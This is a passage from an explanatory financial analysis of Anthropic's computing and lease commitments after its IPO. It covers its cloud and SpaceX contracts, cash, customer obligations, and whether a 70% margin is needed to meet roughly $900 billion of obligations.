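Spread evenly, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon any shortfall in cash. For example, if it had used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would owe $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

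The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, and Anthropic could end up paying far less. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the original agreement, for $1.25 billion a month, at nearly $45 billion. Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If it gave notice on both agreements as early as possible, they would end by the end of June 2027, and it would owe at most about $28 billion from October 2026 onward, or 23% of the maximum. SpaceX can end the agreements on the same terms.

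Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. As of the first amendment, Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. Including it would raise the latest total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

The smaller contracts are harder to trace. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found a commitment of about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which runs a network of servers. Akamai discloses the deal, but Anthropic doesn't name the company in its prospectus. The annual payment is minor for Anthropic but equals 39% of Akamai's revenue. The annual value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a young data center company, is about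 23 times Nscale's revenue. A supplier that has to grow that much to fulfill one contract could easily deliver late, and Anthropic would then have to find the capacity elsewhere.

### Cloud services and equipment leases

In a cloud service agreement, the supplier owns the chips, runs the data center and charges Anthropic to use them. In an equipment lease, Anthropic rents specific chips for a fixed term and arranges a building and power for them. Leasing is usually cheaper per hour but riskier for Anthropic, which has to keep paying rent on those chips even if newer ones make them uneconomical.

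"Non-cancellable" therefore means slightly different things for cloud services and equipment. Anthropic must spend a minimum amount on cloud services, whether or not it uses the capacity. For equipment, it must pay rent on specific machines until the lease ends. In either case, a supplier that doesn't deliver can lose its right to the money. Suppliers also bear the risk that Anthropic won't have the money when it falls due.

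AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The three minimum cloud-spending commitments make up $276.2 billion of the non-cancellable amount. Much of the rest is probably chip leases.

As of June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By September 30, that amount had grown to $451.2 billion, half of Anthropic's total commitments, according to AIStockWire. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others take effect only if the landlord obtains financing or permits.

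Some of the power agreements run for 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases, so a data center with a 20-year power supply would need three more sets of chips after the first lease ended. Unless Anthropic has already contracted for those replacements, the $900.9 billion doesn't include their cost, and the low payments scheduled for the 2040s aren't a forecast of its computing costs in that decade.

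### Why a commitment is neither a debt nor an expense

Suppose Anthropic signs a contract in 2026 to buy $10 billion of cloud capacity in 2028. Because the supplier hasn't provided any capacity yet, Anthropic owes nothing and records no expense in 2026, so its gross margin doesn't change. Investors can see the contract only in the notes to the accounts.

In 2028, the supplier delivers and the $10 billion becomes an expense. If the chips spend 30% of their time serving paying customers, about $3 billion counts as cost of revenue and lowers the gross margin. Most of the other $7 billion counts as research and development. The margin after all compute costs falls by $10 billion divided by revenue, even if half of the chips sit idle.

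Leases go onto the balance sheet earlier. When a lease of more than a year starts, US accounting rules require the tenant to record the present value of the remaining rent as a liability and the right to use the equipment as an asset. Much of the $451.2 billion could therefore become a liability over the next few years without Anthropic signing anything new.

Some of Anthropic's chip rent may turn into ordinary debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts notes (promises to pay later) in place of quarterly rent, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the principal every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period".

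Broadcom has also taken on some of the risk that Anthropic won't make its lease payments to others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that a separate financing vehicle bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

The balance sheet can also overstate what Anthropic will have to pay. At the end of September, Anthropic recorded a liability of $130.5 billion for convertible notes held by Amazon, largely because Amazon can exchange them for shares that have become far more valuable. Zinner puts the principal of Amazon's remaining older loans at $6.2 billion. Anthropic will never pay most of the $130.5 billion in cash. It probably will pay the hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts that are not included in its liabilities.

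### Why news reports gave such different totals

Fortune alone published totals of $475 billion, $567 billion, $630 billion and $750 billion within about a day of the October filing. These and the later totals count different sets of contracts:

| Total ($ billion) | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 389.9 | Kahn | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| 441 | Tully | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts |
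| 475 | Kahn | Cloud computing from the four companies above and others, including Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to 567 | Forlini | Planned spending on computing |
| 630 | Tully | All seven contracts, covering cloud services and equipment leases |
| 671.5 | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts, without data center leases |
| Up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations as of November 10 |

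Kahn mistakenly calls the $389.9 billion a minimum. It is the sum of the three cloud minimums in the October filing and the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. The cloud minimums alone totaled $269.4 billion, which rose to $276.2 billion a week later when Anthropic increased its commitment to Google.

Tully's $441 billion is more useful for judging whether Anthropic could survive a fall in demand, because it excludes payments the company could avoid by canceling. AIStockWire's non-cancellable figure is nearly the same, although its overall total is about $40 billion higher than Tully's. AIStockWire leaves data center leases out of its total because a tenant often resells the space as cloud computing, so counting both the lease and the cloud contract could count the same money twice.

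The $900.9 billion is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed, but it combines firm and conditional payments. Press accounts don't break it down by contract, so it is unclear how much of the SpaceX maximum it includes.

OpenAI has also made commitments of this size. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for the company. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed the cancellation terms for most of that amount.

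### What customers have promised Anthropic

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it about 1.5% of what it has committed to pay its own suppliers. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it has not yet earned, on September 30, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. The $13.8 billion equals about 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

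The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Accounting rules let companies omit contracts of a year or less from this figure, and a customer that pays by the token can spend heavily for years without committing to anything. Still, many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn explains, while Anthropic can't do the same with its largest suppliers.

So far, customers have used that freedom to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But that figure covers a period of extraordinary growth, and it doesn't measure how the same customers would behave in a recession or after a rival released a better model.

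Five customers accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, though none accounted for more than 10%. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue over the same period, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. The company might have to give up some of that revenue to enforce its rules.

To narrow the mismatch, Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. These contracts reduce the margin on each token but make revenue more dependable. A company with large fixed payments could reasonably accept that trade, even though it moves gross margin away from Rolfes's 70% target.

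Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described another safeguard at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said the company plans its computing capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are sound, demand should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. The third-quarter capacity shortage is consistent with his account, since Anthropic had evidently ordered too little the year before. But Anthropic signed the Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts in 2026, after he spoke, and outsiders can't tell whether they fit the plan without seeing the company's forecasts.

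### Cash, the IPO and suppliers' financing

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, according to Sacra. This consisted of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion that it could borrow under existing credit agreements. The total is about twice the payments due over the following 12 months.

Anthropic won't have to pay the whole $70.7 billion from savings, because it already pays for its computing out of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash after those costs. Tully gives $3.93 billion for the first half, so about $2.7 billion came in the third quarter, even though Anthropic reported an operating loss for that quarter.

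Current revenue doesn't yet cover the increase in the computing bill, which rises by about $31 billion, from an annual rate of $39 billion to $70.7 billion. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, operations would offset about $11 billion of that increase, and Anthropic would use up roughly $20 billion of its cash in a year. It could afford that, but the payments average $117 billion a year from October 2027, so its September cash wouldn't last long without more revenue.

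The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering in Anthropic's IPO was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The terms announced a week earlier had included a separate $26 billion share placement. If Anthropic sold all the base shares itself and completed the placement in full, its cash and short-term investments would rise from $131.9 billion to about $239 billion before fees.

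The net proceeds could be lower because existing shareholders also planned to sell shares in the offering, and Anthropic said in its amended filing that it would receive nothing from those sales. Anthropic could also have raised more than the base amount if the underwriters used their option to buy additional shares from the company.

Suppliers have offered further financing, with conditions. Google will provide up to $20 billion through December 2030, but this falls by up to $10 billion if Google exercises its right to buy shares alongside the IPO. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, so part of this financing could be unavailable when weak sales make the computing bills hard to pay.

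## Does Anthropic need a 70% margin to meet its commitments?

Anthropic could meet its commitments with a margin well below 70% after all compute costs, but it would need much more revenue than it has now. At its third-quarter costs, it would break even at a margin of about 45%, or about 27% before stock-based pay and a non-cash donation charge. If Rolfes meant gross margin as accountants define it, Anthropic's was already about 85% in the first half of 2026.

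### The case for a high margin

Rolfes didn't spell out his argument, but we can reconstruct most of it from what he told Morningstar. Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, and it has to keep training new models. A thin margin leaves little for staff, failed training runs or the extra computing it would need to expand in markets such as finance and healthcare. In the second part of the interview, he added that late data centers could force Anthropic to limit usage or buy scarcer, more expensive capacity elsewhere. He wanted to see free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) that Anthropic wouldn't have to spend on the next generation of computing.

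The filing gave him more reason to worry. In November he told Davis (*Anthropic's IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks*, 2026) that Anthropic had committed at least $855 billion to computing and infrastructure, mostly under fixed or minimum terms.

Fixed costs make a thin margin dangerous when sales fall. Two hypothetical companies each have $100 of revenue and spend $27 on everything except computing. One has a 44% margin after all computing costs, so it spends $56 on computing and keeps $17. The other has a 70% margin and keeps $43. If revenue falls by 20% and neither can cut any costs, the first company loses $3 and the second still makes $23.

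So a higher margin is safer, but this doesn't show that a company needs 70%. In the same example, a company with a 50% margin would still make $3 after the fall. A company would need a 70% margin to avoid a loss only if its revenue fell 43% and it cut no costs. Even then, it could cover a loss from its savings for a while.

Rolfes may have taken the 70% figure from existing forecasts. Bajarin and Weinbach had reported a rough consensus that the margin would be in the 70s in 2028, and Anthropic's own leaked forecast for that year was 77%. Both figures subtract only the cost of serving customers. If they were his source, he was comparing a margin that subtracts training costs with a target that doesn't.

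### Can the June and September thresholds be reconciled?

Rolfes's June note held that a gross margin of 40% to 50% was enough for a $965 billion valuation, provided that revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. He set out four scenarios:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | 2030 revenue ($ billion) | 2030 free cash flow ($ billion) | Value today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
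| Bear | Below 35% | 15–20% | 150–200 | 25–40 | 180–290 |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | 250–350 | 75–120 | 550–875 |
| Priced in | 40–50% | 30–35% | 345–450 | 120–135 | 965 |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | 400–500 | 160–225 | 1,150–1,650 |

The base and priced-in scenarios have the same margins. Only revenue separates them, and it accounts for $90 billion to $415 billion of value.

To value the company from its cash flow, Rolfes assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. Dividing by the 9% difference makes each dollar of 2030 cash flow worth about $11 in 2030, or about $7 today after discounting at 12% for four years. A $965 billion valuation would therefore require roughly $137 billion of free cash flow in 2030, close to the top of his range.

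The same method may explain the 70% gross margin Rolfes attached to a $2 trillion valuation. Doubling the valuation roughly doubles the required cash flow, to between $249 billion and $280 billion. In the priced-in scenario, the free cash flow margin is 10 to 15 points below the gross margin, so a 70% gross margin would leave 55% to 60%. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $415 billion to $510 billion, almost exactly the range in his bull scenario. With a free cash flow margin of 30% to 35%, it would need $710 billion to $930 billion. Rolfes never published this calculation, but if he thought Anthropic could sell at most about $500 billion in 2030, it could reach $2 trillion only with a gross margin near 70%.

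The June threshold also looks too low for its purpose. Rolfes measured the 44% after all computing costs, so a free cash flow margin of 30% to 35% would leave only 9% to 14% of revenue for salaries, sales, taxes and other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing were 27% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge. If they fell to 20% and Anthropic paid the 21% US federal corporate tax rate on the remaining profit, it would need a margin of about 58% to 64% after all computing costs to reach the same free cash flow margin. Raising the target therefore made sense as a judgment about valuation.

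Rolfes's scenarios don't show that Anthropic needs a 70% margin to survive. Free cash flow is what remains after Anthropic has paid that year's computing bills. In the priced-in scenario, it would be at least $120 billion in 2030, with a gross margin that Rolfes later described as too low to survive on. Free cash flow is positive even in his bear scenario, where shareholders who bought in at a $965 billion valuation would lose most of their money but suppliers would still be paid.

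The June note also listed results that would make Rolfes more positive about the shares, including a gross margin above 45%. By his own measure, the first-half margin was 45.1%, but he was not persuaded. By early October, he had concluded from a leaked draft of the filing that Anthropic's financials reflected fast growth but not a $2 trillion valuation (Rolfes, 2026, *Anthropic’s Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation*).

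### Microsoft and ServiceNow

Lauricella told Rolfes that Microsoft and ServiceNow have gross margins near 70%. Those margins aren't comparable with Rolfes's 44%, because only his is calculated after research costs.

Anthropic's comparable gross margin is 85%, about 15 points above the level Lauricella gave for the other two. If Anthropic counted its cloud partners' fees as cost of revenue, its margin would fall to about 76%, still above that level.

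This doesn't make Anthropic more profitable than Microsoft, because the comparison changes when research spending is subtracted from both companies' gross margins. The $9.7 billion that Kahn reports for the first half, which is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, was about 60% of revenue. Subtracting it from the gross margin leaves 25%. A software company with a 70% gross margin that spent 20% of its revenue on research would have 50% left.

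A higher gross margin could not close that gap. Even if serving customers cost nothing, Anthropic would have 40% of revenue left after research, ten points short of 50%. To reach 50% with its present gross margin, it would have to lower research spending from 60% of revenue to 35%, either by spending less or by selling more.

### How much revenue would each margin take?

To test the 70% against the commitments, we have to use the margin after all compute, because the contracts cover capacity for training as well as for customers. The formula is:

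Revenue needed = computing bill ÷ (1 − margin)

Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of payments to fall due in the year to September 2027, and an average of about $106 billion a year from October 2026 through 2030. Treating those payments as the whole computing bill gives:

| Margin after all compute | Revenue needed in the year to September 2027 | Steady quarterly growth required | Average annual revenue needed through 2030 |
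|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | $126 billion | 26% | $190 billion |
| 70% | $236 billion | 57% | $354 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and had grown 47% in three months. Anthropic could therefore reach 44% over the next year even if its growth slowed by almost half. To reach 70%, it would have to grow faster than it did in the third quarter and keep that up for a year.

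Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in both rows, whether it ends the year with a 44% or a 70% margin, so its margin depends on how much it sells. Saying that it must raise its margin to 70% to survive these contracts therefore amounts to saying that it must sell $236 billion of Claude instead of $126 billion.

More efficient inference can raise Anthropic's gross margin without making its commitments easier to meet. Suppose Anthropic's engineers halve the computing needed to answer each request. The cost of revenue falls and the gross margin rises, but Anthropic still owes Google and Amazon the same amount. It gains cash only if it sells the freed capacity or uses it to avoid renting more.

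For the same reason, Anthropic could have a high gross margin and still be unable to pay. If it had $100 billion of revenue and a $117 billion computing bill, and 15% of that bill went to serving customers, its gross margin would be 82%, but it would be $17 billion short before paying its employees.

#### What the sums leave out

Payments and expenses don't always fall in the same year, so the margin for any one year could differ from the table even if revenue matched it.

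The bigger simplification is leaving out the computing Anthropic will buy beyond what it has signed for so far. New Street Research expects Anthropic's revenue to exceed $500 billion in 2030 (Seyfferth, 2026, *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*). Existing commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. If Anthropic bought no other computing, $500 billion of revenue would mean a 77% margin after all compute costs.

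But Anthropic probably couldn't sell that much without more chips. If it kept spending 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, its 2030 computing bill would be about $290 billion and its margin 42%. The actual figures depend on how many more tokens each chip produces by then and how much training Anthropic does. The Google chip capacity it expects to buy between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of the commitments table, would add roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly. That alone would lower the 77% margin to about 70%.

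However, Anthropic can decline to sign new computing contracts if demand disappoints. Its existing commitments are therefore the right costs to use when testing whether it can survive, but they are too low for forecasting its margin in a good year.

### Where is the break-even point?

Anthropic breaks even when the revenue left after computing covers all its other costs:

Break-even margin after all compute = costs other than computing ÷ revenue

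Operating expenses totaled $17.5 billion in the third quarter, including $9.9 billion for computing. The other $7.7 billion was 45% of revenue. It included the $2.0 billion donation charge and, according to Dina, $1.7 billion of personnel costs, of which $1.1 billion was stock-based pay. Most of the remaining $4 billion probably went to sales, marketing and cloud partners' fees.

Anthropic pays for neither the donation charge nor stock-based pay in cash, so they don't compete with computing bills for money. They do cost shareholders something, because issuing new shares leaves each existing one with a smaller part of the company. The adjusted operating profits reported by Tully and Nolan exclude both, which makes it possible to calculate two break-even margins for each quarter of 2026:

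| Quarter | Break-even margin, all costs | Break-even margin without stock-based pay and donations | Actual margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 41% | 28% |
| Second | 43% | 33% | 52% |
| Third | 45% | 27% | 42% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's gross margin was about three points below the first threshold, the all-cost one, and that gap corresponds to its $567 million operating loss. The margin was 15 points above the second threshold. Without the donation charge, the all-cost threshold would have been 33%.

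In the third column, the threshold fell by 14 points in six months because revenue grew faster than the costs behind it. Between the second and third quarters, costs other than computing, stock-based pay and donations rose by only about 15 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of those costs, such as the share a cloud partner takes of each dollar it brings in, will grow as fast as sales. Others, such as finance and legal staff, need not grow nearly as fast.

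If the 15-cent rate continued, Anthropic would cover the $70.7 billion bill with revenue of about $93 billion and a margin after all compute of 24%. For a bill of $117 billion, it would need about $147 billion and a margin of 21%. A much less favorable assumption is that other costs, including stock-based pay and donations, stay at 45% of revenue as Anthropic grows. Even then, Anthropic would break even at a 45% margin, with revenue of $129 billion for the first bill and $213 billion for the second.

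At a 70% gross margin, with other costs at 27% of revenue, Anthropic would keep 43 cents of every dollar of revenue before tax. Shareholders might reasonably hope for that much profit, but Anthropic doesn't need it to pay its suppliers.

#### If revenue stopped growing

Anthropic also has savings, so it doesn't have to break even every year. In a harsh test, revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and other cash costs stay at $18 billion, while computing bills rise as scheduled. Anthropic would then fall short by about $21 billion in the first year and about $68 billion a year after that, for a total of roughly $241 billion by the end of 2030.

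If Anthropic received all the money from its IPO and share placement, it would have about $239 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would last almost exactly until the end of 2030, with a margin after all compute costs of about −73% for most of that time. If revenue fell by 20% and stayed there, the money would run out around the spring of 2030.

Anthropic could make its cash last longer by ending the SpaceX agreements, drawing on suppliers' financing or cutting staff. In either scenario, it would struggle to raise new money and would still have around half of its commitments left to meet. The result is bleak for shareholders, but it shows that the company could keep paying with a margin far below 70%.

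### Analysts who expect growth to cover the bill

Most analysts have been positive since the IPO. By December 1, at least a dozen rated the shares a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). The latest buy rating came from Rob Oliver at the investment bank Baird, who thought investors were too pessimistic about AI and expected businesses to adopt it quickly over the coming year. Buy ratings are opinions about the share price and don't directly measure Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers, but few analysts would recommend shares in a company they expected to default.

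钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius, an investment research firm, expects Anthropic's long-run operating margin to exceed 30%, helped by a lower cost per task and by research taking a smaller share of revenue. If costs other than computing fell to 20% of revenue, a 30% operating margin would mean a 50% margin after all computing costs. Melius based a price target 87% above the $83 offering price on that forecast, so even a very optimistic analyst doesn't have to assume a 70% margin.

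In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Malik Ahmed Khan (2026), an analyst at PitchBook's parent company, cites Anthropic's computing contracts, pricing power and pace of research as reasons to expect unusually good returns on its investments for ten years. Capacity is scarce, and a competitor without such contracts may have to turn customers away. Khan also argues that businesses will keep paying more for the best models, as they have for the best software. This is a fair answer to Rolfes as long as demand stays ahead of supply, but the contracts become a problem if it doesn't.

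Khan (2026), in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, gives that valuation as his base case. By the method in Rolfes's June note, it would require $211 billion to $238 billion of free cash flow in 2030. With New Street's figure of $500 billion in revenue, that is a free cash flow margin of 42% to 48%, close to what Rolfes had paired with a gross margin of 55% or more. A $1.7 trillion valuation thus seems possible without a 70% gross margin, but only with revenue more than seven times the current rate.

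Other firms rely on similar expectations. In its first report on Anthropic, William Blair praised the size of the market and the profitability of the company's business model, and said a fair share price could reach $130 to $150, according to 中金在线's *大行评级丨William Blair：首次覆盖Anthropic给予“跑赢大盘”评级* (2026). Wedbush set a target of $120, according to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026).

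SemiAnalysis's forecasts give some idea of how reliable such optimism is. In July, Brookhart and colleagues predicted a third-quarter operating profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported a loss, but the forecast would have been right without the donation charge. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, the firm also thought run-rate revenue could reach $300 billion by the end of 2027. At that level, a $117 billion bill would leave a 61% margin after all compute costs.

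The optimists also expect computing to get cheaper as Anthropic replaces short-term capacity. Dina notes that TechCrunch considered the third-quarter fall in the margin more likely to be temporary than lasting. Cheaper capacity would lower the cost of whatever Anthropic has yet to buy, but it can't reduce the commitments, which already reflect the prices in the long-term contracts.

### Why others worry about demand

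Tully considers the locked-in computing costs the main risk in an otherwise strong set of accounts. He also notes that Anthropic has started to buy some chips outright for data centers that other companies run. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. A company that rents chips can pay for growth gradually from the resulting sales, but one that buys them has to pay before they bring in any revenue. This supports Rolfes's point that a thin margin makes expansion harder.

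Lorica's more specific reason to doubt that growth will continue is that much of Anthropic's early success came from software developers, who may not be typical customers. When writing software gets cheaper, companies tend to write more of it, so they keep buying tokens. But an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. If most office work is more like processing claims than programming, revenue could level off long before it reaches the hundreds of billions in the optimistic forecasts.

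The margin would fall quickly if growth slowed. If revenue grew by 5% a quarter instead of 47%, Anthropic would take in about $77 billion in the year to September 2027. After a $70.7 billion bill for all compute, its margin would be 8%. It would use about $14 billion of its cash, which it can easily afford for one year, but the bills are larger after that.

A few large customers could cause such a slowdown by leaving. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, writes that two clients bring in nearly a quarter of revenue and that many top customers have no long-term contract. The revenue share can't be right for the first nine months of 2026, when no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, so two could have brought in at most 20%. Terrats, whose company builds on Claude, thinks the skeptics are right about these weaknesses but shortsighted about the investment.

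Another uncertainty is how long Anthropic can go without a new model, because customers move to the latest release quickly. In an essay at the end of November, Amodei said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until January. MarketWatch reports that Ygal Arounian of Wedbush told clients he expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer. Anthropic can use the chips for customers or other research in the meantime, but waiting saves little money because most of its contracts charge for the capacity either way.
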